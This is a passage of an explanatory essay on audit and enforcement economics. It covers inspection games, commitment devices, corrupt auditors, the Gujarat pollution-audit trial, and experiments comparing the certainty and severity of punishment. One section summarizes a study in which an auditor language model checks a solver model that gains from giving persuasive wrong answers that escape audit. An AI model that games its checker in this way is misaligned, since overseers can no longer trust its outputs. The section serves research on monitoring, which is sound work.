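Rewarding people whom an audit clears could let the tax office save on audits if it can commit to an audit policy, but without that commitment the same reward can increase cheating. Suppose the buyer keeps a penalty of 20,000 but must pay the supplier 1,000 whenever an audit confirms that a batch was tested. An audit that finds nothing wrong now costs the buyer 1,400, so auditing is worthwhile only if cheating is more common. The share of untested batches rises from 1.7% to 5.8%.

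Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman, Martin Sefton and Ailko van der Veen (2014) tested this prediction in *Encouraging Compliance*. In their experiment, one player chose whether to comply with a standard while another chose whether to pay for an inspection. In some groups, players caught breaking the standard were fined, and in others, players found complying in an inspection received a bonus. In theory, the fines should increase compliance and the bonuses should reduce it. The fines did deter violations, but the bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

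Heiko Rauhut (2009) tested Tsebelis's claim more directly in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* Players could steal money from one another, and inspectors could pay to check on them. When the punishment was more severe, inspectors checked less often, as Tsebelis predicted. But players also stole less, which his theory rules out.

Rauhut and Marcel Junker then used computer simulations to look for behavior that would produce these results. The best explanation was that people have a limited ability to predict what others will do and to learn from experience. A thief who sees that the punishment has risen may steal less without considering that inspectors will inspect less often. If so, people who have dealt with the same inspectors for years might behave more as Tsebelis expects than students who meet in a laboratory for an hour.

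Nosenzo and his co-authors (2016) later had employers and workers play an inspection game repeatedly, and let the employers reward or punish the workers as they wished. When employers could do this only after an inspection, rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well. When they could do it at any time, rewards worked better. A supplier that values the buyer's goodwill may likewise run its tests even when audits are too rare to deter it from skipping them.

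### Contracts for a principal who cannot commit

A principal who knows that it will be tempted to skip audits can allow for this in the contract. Fahad Khalil studied such contracts in *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997). *Essays on Corruption and Enforcement* (Henke 2016) summarizes Khalil's argument that commitment is normally better because a principal can make everyone honest by binding itself to pay for audits that it will later regard as wasteful. Without commitment, the principal must tolerate enough cheating for the audits to recover their cost.

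The principal can reduce the amount of cheating needed to make audits worthwhile by making each discovery more valuable. In one of Henke's models, the most the principal can take from a cheat is the cheat's pay. The principal therefore asks less productive agents to produce more than would otherwise be efficient, and pays them accordingly. Productive agents who pretend to be less productive then have more to lose, and the principal has more reason to audit.

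Henke also describes a case where the principal should prefer not to commit. Suppose the tax office gets a hunch about each return after it arrives, perhaps from an anonymous tip, and the hunch is right 80% of the time. The office would like to promise to audit only suspicious returns. But if the promise made everyone honest, each audit would waste money, and the office would save money by claiming that no return looked suspicious. Nobody could contradict it, because only the office knows its hunches. An office that wants everyone to be honest therefore has to ignore its hunches and audit 30% of all low reports.

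An office that makes no promise can use its hunches. In the tax example, it audits 37.5% of the low reports that look suspicious and none of the others, and only about 6% of high earners lie. It raises about 14.1 per taxpayer, compared with 12 under commitment. In this example, not committing is better if the hunches are right at least 56% of the time. If the office could prove its hunches to others, it could commit to acting on them and raise 14.25 with no lying. Henke's result also requires limits on what the office can pay or charge after an audit, because a refund covering the office's audit costs would remove its temptation to skip audits.

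### Whether the principal will impose the penalty

A principal who finds cheating in an audit may still not want to impose a ruinous penalty. Suppose the contract sets the penalty at 50,000, which is everything the supplier owns. Collecting it would bankrupt the supplier, and the buyer would have to spend 30,000 to find and approve a new one. The buyer would gain only 20,000 by insisting on the full penalty, so both sides would be better off agreeing on any payment between 20,000 and 50,000. If the supplier expects them to settle halfway, at 35,000, the audit rate has to be at least 2.9% instead of 2% to deter cheating.

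The F in F ≥ g/p is therefore the penalty the supplier expects to pay after any bargaining. Raising the figure in the contract does not strengthen deterrence if the two sides would still settle for the same amount. The buyer could make the full penalty more believable by keeping a second approved supplier, or by having a third party hold a deposit and release it to the buyer automatically when an audit finds cheating.

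Courts can also undermine severe penalties by convicting fewer people. McCubbin cites a 1995 study in which Andreoni found that heavier penalties reduced crime directly but also reduced conviction rates enough to cancel the effect.

A milder punishment may sometimes work just as well. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, models a long relationship in which one party can deceive the other and the other can pay to check. Lukyanov shows that a temporary punishment that everyone can see can support the same behavior as ending the relationship after a proven deception. For example, a buyer that depends on its supplier would be more willing to audit every batch at the supplier's expense for several months than to lose the supplier.

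### Ways to commit to auditing

The buyer can make a skipped audit visible by using a public lottery to choose the batches. The contract could give each batch a number and require an audit whenever that number matches the last digits of the next national lottery draw after shipping. The supplier cannot know in advance which batches will be chosen, and afterwards anyone can check whether the buyer audited the right ones. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began using public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit, and invited journalists and political parties to watch.

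Public selection answers part of an objection that Reinganum and Wilde raised in 1986. According to McCubbin, they argued that individual taxpayers cannot tell whether the IRS has followed its announced strategy, and that no higher authority can force it to. She replies that if the IRS promised to audit everyone in some group and did not, at least some of them would notice.

The contract can also make the buyer pay for skipping an audit. If the buyer owes 500 for each missing audit report, it will prefer to spend 400 on the audit. But if the supplier receives the 500, the two can agree to skip the audit and share the 400 they save. A supplier that had skipped the test would have even more reason to agree. The money should therefore go to a third party, such as a charity.

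The buyer can also delegate the decision to an auditor whose pay depends on doing the audits. For example, the buyer could pay an inspection firm in advance for sixty audits a year, with no refunds, so that the buyer saves nothing by cancelling one. McCubbin describes a similar theory of tax audits by Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee (1989). In their model, the government cannot commit itself to particular audits, but it can achieve as much as if it could by fixing the audit budget and a formula for the auditor's pay in advance. When everyone reports truthfully and there are no fines to collect, the auditor earns the most by spending exactly the planned amount on audits.

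One objection is that a government able to break a promise to audit could also break a promise about the auditor's pay. Once the honest reports are in, it could offer the auditor the full salary for doing nothing and save the cost of the audits. Melumad and Mookherjee answer that legislators find it hard to change officials' incentives outside the yearly budget process. The buyer and the inspection firm face no such difficulty, and could secretly agree to skip audits in exchange for a partial refund. The supplier could guard against this by asking to see the audit reports.

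A buyer that deals with many suppliers over many years can also rely on its reputation, since suppliers who learn that it has stopped auditing will stop testing. In Lukyanov's model, the checks are public, and the inspected party believes that the inspector may be one who always checks. Each check strengthens this belief, and a single failure to check destroys it. The inspector can check less as the other party builds a record of honesty. In the model, a burst of inspections is also followed by a cluster of broken relationships, because the checks expose deceptions.

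Concern for its reputation is less likely to keep a buyer auditing when random audits are rare, because a supplier can infer little from a period without them. If the buyer audits 5% of batches, the chance of seeing no audits stays above 5% until a supplier has shipped about sixty batches. If it audits 1%, that takes about three hundred. The buyer could therefore stop auditing for a long time before a single supplier became suspicious. Suppliers who shared their audit records would find out much sooner, so a buyer who wants them to trust its audit rate should publish its audits. The difficulty of noticing that audits have stopped is also a reason to keep the audit rate above the level that the maximal-penalty result suggests.

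Finally, the buyer can plant violations for the auditor to find. Suppose that two of every hundred batches it sends for audit are decoys, which the buyer has left untested and given a false certificate. Instead of a fee for each audit, it pays the auditor 20,000 for each decoy found. The reward averages 400 per audit, which covers the auditor's costs, so the decoys add little to what the buyer already spends. An auditor who does not look will find no decoys and receive no reward. If a reward of 20,000 is too risky for the auditor, the buyer can plant ten decoys per hundred batches and pay 4,000 for each. It must also charge the auditor for wrongly condemning tested batches, or the auditor could collect every reward by condemning every batch.

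Decoys may also help auditors stay alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If auditors behave the same way, a threat that stops nearly all cheating also makes the remaining cheating harder to catch. Airport security staff face this problem with weapons, and many X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags to test the staff.

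### A language model and its auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training language models. One model, the solver, answers a question, and a second, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. A challenge triggers a check that takes more resources. Training rewards or penalizes both models according to the result. The researchers assume only that training makes rewarded behavior more likely, not that either model thinks about its rewards.

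In the basic version, the solver gains Ω from misbehaving, for example by giving a persuasive wrong answer. Its reward is r_A for a good answer or one that escapes an audit, and r_M for a bad answer that the auditor catches. The auditor gains r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for each audit, and pays a further r_fp for challenging a good answer. In the mixed equilibrium,

probability of a good answer = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

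and

probability of an audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

Suppose Ω, r_A, r_audit and r_fp are all 1, r_M is −1 and r_catch is 4. The solver then gives good answers 60% of the time, and the auditor checks half of all answers. Making the punishment harsher by lowering r_M to −9 reduces the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 60%. Increasing the auditor's reward for a catch from 4 to 9 raises that share to 80%.

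Models in training may never settle at this equilibrium, because they adjust gradually and nothing reliably moves them towards it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. They aim to keep the two models near a state in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to intervene, even though this state is not an equilibrium.

They tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor either accepted the program or wrote a test meant to expose a bug. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favoring those that had recently worked well but still trying the others. It scored a correct program highest, followed by a caught error, no answer, and an undetected error.

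At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were wrong programs. With changing rewards, this fell to 28.6%. The best of the main alternatives, which kept one set of rewards throughout, ended at 59.8%, so changing the rewards led to 52% fewer wrong programs. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test, 56.8% of the solver's responses were wrong programs, compared with 84.0% for a solver trained with a simpler fixed reward, a reduction of 32%.

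Much of the improvement on LiveCodeBench came from declining to answer. The programs the solver wrote were correct more often than those of the other models, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained with the simpler fixed reward. On the researchers' scale of value, it scored below the original, untrained model. The researchers attribute this to a change in difficulty, because the solver had learned when to decline by training on a different set of problems. They also trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. And because they compared whole sets of rewards, they did not isolate whether a harsher penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less, as the theory predicts.

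## Keeping the auditor honest

If the buyer audits only 1% of batches, it needs a penalty of 100,000 to deter a supplier who saves 1,000 by skipping a test. An auditor who earns a few hundred for the inspection decides whether the supplier owes that penalty. A supplier caught with an untested batch would pay the auditor almost 100,000 for a clean report, and an honest supplier would pay to avoid a false report of a violation. A buyer that does its own audits and keeps the penalty can gain 100,000 by inventing a violation.

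Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, distinguish bribery by the guilty, extortion from the innocent, and framing, where the enforcer actually reports an innocent person. All three weaken deterrence. In their model, the two sides bargain, and the enforcer gets a share λ of the penalty as a bribe. The enforcer can also threaten some innocent people with a false report and collect the same amount from them. If the auditor can do this in a fraction θ of audits of honest suppliers, cheating costs the supplier pλF on average and honesty costs θpλF. Cheating therefore does not pay if

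(1 − θ)λpF ≥ g.

Suppose the auditor gets half of the penalty and could get a false accusation upheld in a fifth of audits. With an audit rate of 1% and a penalty of 100,000, cheating costs the supplier 500 on average and honesty costs 100. The difference of 400 is too small to deter a supplier who saves 1,000 by cheating. The buyer would have to audit 2.5% of batches or raise the penalty to 250,000.

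### When the buyer keeps the penalty

Let s be the share of the penalty that the buyer keeps, q the probability that someone exposes a false finding, and K what the buyer then loses. Inventing a violation gains the buyer sF and costs it qK on average, so the buyer prefers an honest finding if

qK ≥ sF, or equivalently K ≥ sF/q.

If the buyer keeps the whole penalty of 100,000 and has a 10% chance of exposure, K must be at least 1,000,000. If an exposed buyer also has to return the penalty, 900,000 is enough.

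This is the supplier's condition, pF ≥ g, with the buyer in the supplier's place. Since F must be at least g/p, K must be at least sg/(pq), so halving the audit rate doubles both minimum penalties. The buyer's wealth therefore limits the penalty it can be trusted to collect. If the buyer keeps the whole penalty and can lose at most 200,000, F must be 20,000 or less to remove its reason to invent violations, and the audit rate must then be at least 5%.

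Paying the penalty to a charity removes the temptation, but it also gives a buyer that cannot commit to auditing one less reason to audit. The table shows both effects for a penalty of 20,000 and a 10% chance of exposure. An audit still costs 400, and an untested batch still does 3,000 of harm.

| Share of the penalty the buyer keeps | Untested batches needed to make audits worthwhile | Smallest K that deters invented violations |
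|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 0 |
| 25% | 5.0% | 50,000 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 100,000 |
| 100% | 1.7% | 200,000 |

A buyer that has bound itself to audit, for example through a public lottery, does not need a share of the penalty, so the charity should receive all of it. The auditor should report directly to the charity, because otherwise a supplier caught cheating could pay the buyer 10,000 to hide a finding that would cost the supplier 20,000.

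### Rewarding a hired auditor

The buyer can offer a hired auditor a reward r for each violation reported. An auditor who takes a bribe gives up the reward, so a larger reward makes bribery less attractive but makes framing the innocent more attractive. Polinsky and Shavell derive a condition for preventing each.

With a bribe, the supplier avoids the penalty F and the auditor gives up the reward r, so together they gain F − r. They will not agree to a bribe if their combined expected fines for bribery are at least that large. Suppose investigators expose 10% of bribes, and the supplier then pays a fine of 100,000 and the auditor 50,000. The expected fines total 15,000, so the reward must be at least F − 15,000 to deter bribery.

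An auditor who frames an honest supplier keeps the reward, r, unless someone exposes the false report. If the chance of exposure is 10% and exposure costs the auditor 50,000, the auditor does not expect to gain from framing as long as 0.9r ≤ 5,000, so the reward can be at most about 5,560.

With a penalty of 20,000, any reward between 5,000 and 5,560 prevents both bribery and framing. If the penalty were 100,000, the reward would have to be at least 85,000 to prevent bribery, and the auditor would then profit from framing. The buyer can prevent both only if the penalty is at most about 20,560, and at that penalty the audit rate must be at least 4.9%.

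Polinsky and Shavell nonetheless find that the state should set the largest possible penalty, because bribes rise with it. If the auditor's reward is 5,560 and the two sides split the benefit of a bribe equally, a cheat facing a penalty of 100,000 loses about 60,000 on average when caught, so the buyer needs to audit only 1.7% of batches. Raising the penalty above 20,560 therefore still adds to deterrence, though only half as much as it would with an honest auditor. But if a supplier cheats anyway, perhaps because its laboratory is closed, the buyer will receive a clean report and use the untested parts.

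In their model, when no reward prevents both kinds of corruption, the best policy is to prevent one and tolerate the other. In one example, the fine for an offence is $10,000 and enforcers have strong bargaining power. The best reward is $638, just low enough to prevent framing, and offenders pay bribes of about $7,500 instead of the fine. In another example, enforcers have less bargaining power, so bribes would be smaller and weaken deterrence more. Enforcers also have fewer chances to frame people. The best reward is then $9,600, which ends bribery but lets enforcers extort nearly $9,400 from each innocent person they can threaten.

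Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that the state should punish bribery and framing as heavily as possible but leave extortion unpunished. An enforcer who is afraid to extort money from an innocent person will frame that person instead, which leaves the victim worse off. They acknowledge that punishing extortion could help if enforcers have to work to create opportunities for framing, since that work would become less profitable, or if many of the enforcers who threaten to frame people are bluffing.

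Punishing bribery can also backfire if the hope of a bribe is what makes the auditor look for violations. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and find that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. For example, suppose 2% of batches are untested, a careful inspection takes effort that the auditor values at 400, and each untested batch brings a bribe of 50,000. Looking for violations then earns the auditor an average of 1,000 per audit. If heavier fines reduce the auditor's net gain from a bribe to 15,000, looking earns only 300, so the auditor stops. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate them. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this conclusion assumes there is no upper limit on fines.

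### Letting the auditor keep the whole penalty

If the auditor's reward for reporting a violation equals the supplier's penalty, the supplier cannot offer a bribe worth more to the auditor than the reward. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed such a system for law enforcement, in which private firms would investigate and prosecute offences and keep the fines. To discourage baseless cases, a firm that lost in court would have to pay the defendant's legal costs.

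Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that this defeats the purpose of a high fine, which is to save money on catching offenders. In their model, a higher fine leads competing private enforcers to catch a larger share of offenders.

Suppose any inspection firm may audit the supplier's batches and keep a penalty of 100,000 for each violation it finds. On one day in ten, the laboratory is closed and testing a batch costs 5,000. A buyer that wants tests only on ordinary days would audit 1% of batches. But at that rate, one audit in ten finds an untested batch, so an audit earns an average of 10,000 and costs 400. More firms will start auditing until they cover 5% of batches. At that point the supplier begins to test even during closures, and few violations are left to find. Audits then cost 20 per batch instead of 4, and the supplier spends 5,000 on each closure-day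 test, which prevents only 3,000 of harm.

Giving one firm the exclusive right to audit creates the opposite problem. The paper *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* notes that enforcers who earn money from each detection will foresee that strong deterrence reduces their income. The firm would earn the most by auditing slightly less than 1% of this supplier's batches, because the supplier would then skip every test and the firm would collect almost 1,000 per batch in penalties.

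An auditor who keeps the penalty also has a strong reason to invent violations. Mishra and Mookherjee's *Controlling Collusion and Extortion* cites the history of tax farming, in which private collectors kept the taxes they raised. Collectors extracted bribes by threatening to overstate people's incomes and accuse them of evasion.

Their remedy combines appeals with lower penalties. Suppose the supplier would appeal a false finding, and the appeal would expose it 80% of the time. The auditor will not invent a violation if exposure means returning the 100,000 penalty and losing at least another 25,000. If the chance of exposure were only 10%, that additional loss would have to be at least 900,000.

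The auditor can still invent violations too small to be worth an appeal. Suppose an appeal costs the supplier 1,000, refunded only if it succeeds, and has a 20% chance of failing. The supplier will then accept an invented penalty of up to 250, because appealing would cost just as much on average: a 20% chance of paying 1,250, the penalty plus the appeal fee. Mishra and Mookherjee would let the auditor take this 250 but reduce every official penalty by the same amount. An honest supplier would receive 250 at each audit, which the auditor would then extort. The buyer could recover the money by paying the auditor 250 less per audit, and deterrence would be the same as with an honest auditor. But if the auditor is too poor to accept the lower pay, the buyer bears the cost.

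### Giving the auditor something to lose

Becker and Stigler also proposed paying enforcers enough that they would be afraid to lose their jobs. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their reasoning with an enforcer who earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. An enforcer caught taking a bribe b loses the job and has to settle for v. If the chance of being caught is q and a caught enforcer does not keep the bribe, honesty pays if

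q(w − v) ≥ (1 − q)b, or equivalently w − v ≥ b(1 − q)/q.

If a penalty of 100,000 leads to bribes of 50,000 and the chance of exposure is 10%, the auditor's job must be worth 450,000 more than the alternative. With a penalty of 20,000 and bribes of 10,000, the figure is 90,000. The auditor can earn this premium over many years, but must still have that much to lose whenever a supplier offers a bribe.

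The buyer can recover the cost of the premium by charging auditors an entrance fee, or it can require a bond instead. Rasmusen reports that surety companies generally guarantee bonds of five to twenty times a contractor's net worth and charge 0.6% of the bond a year. This guarantee ensures that the buyer receives the money, but the auditor still can't lose more than its own wealth and future business.

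Ortner and Chassang (2017) show in *Making Corruption Harder* that the buyer may be able to reduce the cost by keeping each auditor's pay secret from the supplier. In the simplest version of their model, the supplier offers the auditor a bribe, and the auditor accepts if it exceeds the expected loss from being fired.

Suppose the buyer audits 5% of batches and the penalty is 40,000. Cheating is unprofitable only if a supplier who is caught expects to lose at least 20,000. If an auditor who takes a bribe has a 10% chance of being exposed, the auditor will refuse any bribe up to 20,000 only if being fired would cost them 200,000. The buyer could put 200,000 at stake for every auditor, or for a random half of them and nothing for the rest.

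A caught supplier who doesn't know which kind of auditor it faces can offer slightly more than 20,000, which every auditor will accept, or a token bribe, which only half will accept. The other half will report the violation, which costs the supplier 40,000. Either way, the supplier loses about 20,000 on average, enough to make cheating unprofitable. The average amount at stake is only 100,000, and the best spread of auditors' pay over many levels would reduce it to about 61,000. Ortner and Chassang find that randomizing saves more than half of the cost whenever the penalty is at least twice the loss a caught supplier must face to deter cheating.

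They compare the well-paid auditors to the undercover police in Operation Ampscam, who posed as electrical inspectors in New York City and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who might be dealing with a police officer cannot count on a small bribe being accepted.

Random pay works less well if the supplier is already unsure which auditors it can bribe. Auditors differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and only they know how much. Ortner and Chassang find that random pay is better than equal pay when most auditors have few scruples and progressively fewer have strong ones, but equal pay is better when strong scruples are more common than weak ones. Random pay also fails if auditors can prove to the supplier how much they earn, since the supplier could then offer each auditor the smallest bribe they would accept.

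A buyer that doesn't know its auditors' scruples can experiment by changing the pay of a few of them while keeping average pay the same. If these auditors report more violations before suppliers have had time to react, making a small change of the same kind to all auditors' pay will reduce cheating. The number of reports can be misleading after suppliers have adjusted, because a fall may mean either that suppliers are cheating less or that they are bribing more auditors.

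### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested several of these remedies in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required yearly environmental audits of industrial plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

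The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, pay instead depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

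The colleges also repeated some measurements at plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than repeat measurements showed it. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues also found that audit firms working under both systems reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest firms.

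Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

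Paying for accuracy avoids the problem with rewarding violations, because an auditor loses money by reporting either too little pollution or too much. But an auditor's pay could fall by at most 17,500 rupees per audit, which is probably much less than a plant would pay to keep its electricity. The random assignment, the higher basic pay or the fear of losing future work may therefore have mattered more than the bonus. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure from the trial how much each contributed, although they found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

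The trial lasted two years, which may have been too short for plants to find ways around it. Plants and their assigned auditors could eventually learn to trust each other enough to exchange bribes. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012), a research review, found that officials respond to incentives, but that the effects of reforms often fade as officials find other ways to make money.

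## Checking whether the threat changes behaviour

To a risk-neutral supplier, an audit rate of 10% with a penalty of 10,000 is the same threat as an audit rate of 1% with a penalty of 100,000. Real people may respond more to the audit rate, p, than to the penalty, F, as Beccaria believed, or the reverse. They may also fit neither pattern, for instance because they don't know the audit rate.

### What a test has to hold fixed

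If a tax office doubles its audit rate and evasion falls, this shows that audits deter, but doubling the fine might have reduced evasion just as much. To compare the two, a researcher has to raise one and lower the other so that the expected fine, pF, stays constant.

Researchers can seldom tell from crime statistics whether the threat of punishment changes behaviour. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, points out that they have to estimate the chance of punishment from past records, without knowing how many offences took place. More crime also lowers that chance, because overworked police catch a smaller share of offenders. Longer sentences also reduce crime by keeping offenders in prison, whether or not the threat deters anyone.

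Offenders' beliefs about p and F may also differ from the official figures. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, give this as a main reason the two effects are hard to separate. They asked environmental managers at American firms what they would do in written scenarios.

If pF is far below the gain g, most people will cheat under either version of the threat, and if it is far above g, most will be honest under both. A test can therefore find no difference simply because too few participants were close to changing their minds.

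### Experiments with equal expected penalties

Friesen ran a controlled experiment with 139 students at the University of Queensland. The students first chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and their choices showed that 83% were risk averse and 4% liked risk. They then made 30 decisions about whether to pay to comply with a regulation or to break it and risk an inspection and a fine. Each student knew the cost of complying, the inspection rate and the fine, and a random draw at the end decided which choices would count for real money.

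In 16 of the decisions, complying cost more than the expected fine, so breaking the rule paid on average. In these decisions, larger fines deterred better than more frequent inspections. Friesen compared ten pairs of decisions with the same cost and the same expected fine. In six pairs, significantly fewer students complied when inspections were more frequent and the fine was smaller. Compliance rose in two pairs and did not change significantly in the other two. On average, raising the chance of inspection by one percentage point, while cutting the fine to keep the expected fine the same, lowered the chance of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point. Students who had chosen more of the safe lotteries complied more often, as the theory predicts.

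In ten other decisions, the expected fine was larger than the cost of complying, so anyone who does not like risk should comply whatever the mix of p and F. Changing the mix made no significant difference in four of the six comparisons, while one favored certainty and one favored severity. A buyer who sets the penalty above g/p creates the same condition, so Friesen's result gives that buyer little reason to prefer certainty or severity.

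Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *Punishment in a Regulatory Setting*, also found that severity had the larger effect. They used a public goods game, in which each player does better by keeping their money but the group does better if everyone contributes, and they added a fine for players who kept theirs.

Becker inferred from crime data that offenders like risk, which would make them more responsive than students to the certainty of punishment. Michael Block and Vernon Gerety (1995) tested students and prisoners in an experiment on illegal price-fixing. Friesen reports that students responded more to larger fines and prisoners more to a higher chance of detection. But when Block and Gerety measured attitudes to risk directly, using hypothetical choices, they found no difference between the groups.

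Harsher punishment does not always reduce cheating among ordinary participants either. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) let people report their own scores on a five-minute quiz. More frequent checks reduced cheating. But when the chance of a check was only 1%, changing the punishment made no apparent difference, even for participants who could lose their own money.

The low audit rate may explain why this result differs from Friesen's. Payoffs in her compliance decisions ranged from 1 to 21 Australian dollars, so nobody could lose more than 20. With a gain of 5 and a largest possible fine of 20, the inspection rate would have to be at least 25% to make cheating unprofitable on average. Her results support raising a moderate fine in a scheme that already has frequent audits, but they provide little evidence about cutting the audit rate to 1% and multiplying the fine by a hundred.

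Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's scheme for inspecting past offenders more often. They found that compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts, and could explain the difference by assuming that people make imperfect decisions. A buyer who sets the penalty at or slightly above g/p should therefore expect some cheating.

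The effect of a penalty may also depend on who pays it. In the experiment reported in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025), contestants and their managers jointly determined whether a team cheated. Making managers pay part of the fine reduced cheating when fines were high. When fines were low, it did not increase cheating, although the theory predicted that it would.

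### Rewards combined with punishments

According to earlier theory, a rare, large reward for people whom an audit clears can replace frequent audits. *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (Henderson, 2024) tested rewards on 815 people recruited online. Each participant saw the result of a virtual coin flip and could earn about 50 cents more by lying about it. Participants knew the chance of an audit and its consequences.

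| Audit rate | Punishment for a lie | Reward for honesty | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | 24% |
| 1% | $1 | None | 15% |
| 10% | $1 | None | 10% |
| 1% | None | $1 | 27% |
| 10% | None | $1 | 34% |
| 1% | None | $10 | 16% |
| 1% | $1 | $10 | 7% |

In every row, lying raised expected earnings by at least 39 cents, so a risk-neutral participant who cared only about money would always have lied. Most people told the truth even without audits. Adding a 1% chance of losing a dollar lowered the expected value of a lie by only a cent, yet cheating fell from 24% to 15%. A difference of this size could still be due to chance. Raising the audit rate tenfold lowered cheating by only another five percentage points.

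Small rewards did not help and may have done harm. A 1% chance of $10 has the same expected value as a 10% chance of $1, but 16% of participants cheated under the first and 34% under the second. Combining the large reward with the punishment worked best. Henderson suggests that people may react to the fear of punishment, or to the size of a reward, without paying much attention to how likely either is. The punishment was always $1, so the experiment did not test whether a harsher punishment would deter more cheating.

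### Announced audits outside the laboratory

Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to a random selection of people. Some letters said that the authority would certainly audit the recipient, while others said that it would audit half of the people who received them. The fines for evasion stayed the same, so the letters changed only p, the probability of an audit.

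The letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report, and those that said an audit was certain had the larger effect. They made no difference to income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, because people were hiding very little of it. The first round of audits showed that taxpayers had hidden roughly 40% of their self-reported income, but well under 1% of the income that someone else had reported, where a false return was almost sure to conflict with another record.

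Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. In a random group of villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later took samples from the finished roads to estimate their true cost. The share of spending that was missing fell by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%.

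The audit rate had risen 25-fold, yet more than two-thirds of the missing spending remained. An audit deters only if it can lead to a penalty, and auditors could find faulty paperwork more easily than proof that somebody had stolen. In the terms used for the parts supplier, the audit probability p had risen to 100%, but d, the chance that an audit exposes the cheating, was still low. Some officials also sought a different benefit by giving more project jobs to their relatives.

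Both trials show that audits deter cheating when people know about them in advance. However, they compared low or moderate audit rates with very high ones and kept the penalty the same, so neither tested whether a large enough penalty could have made up for a 4% audit rate.

### Fines and prison sentences

Traffic fines are better for isolating the effect of F, since a government can raise the fine without sending out more police. *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2004) studies such changes, including Israel's 1996 increase in the fine for running a red light from 400 to 1,000 shekels. Drivers ran fewer red lights afterwards, although the percentage fall was smaller than the percentage rise in the fine. Drivers with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights than others but responded to fines about as strongly. This does not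 fit the idea that criminals respond to the certainty of punishment but not its severity.

Longer prison sentences have had very uneven effects. In Florida, offenders face much harsher sentences from the day they turn 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending fell by only about 2% at that age. They estimated that 10% longer sentences would reduce youth offending by at most 1.3%.

California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) estimated that it reduced felony arrests in this group by 17 to 20%, a sizeable effect, though the extra prison time was enormous.

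Sentence length mattered more in Italy. In 2006 the government released thousands of prisoners early, but anyone who committed another crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Two people convicted of the same crime could therefore face different penalties for reoffending, depending on when they had entered prison. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago et al., 2009) found that a 10% longer expected sentence reduced reoffending by about 7% over seven months. The results probably differ from Florida's partly because each Italian prisoner knew exactly how much extra time they faced, while a Florida teenager may have had only a vague idea of what would change at 18.

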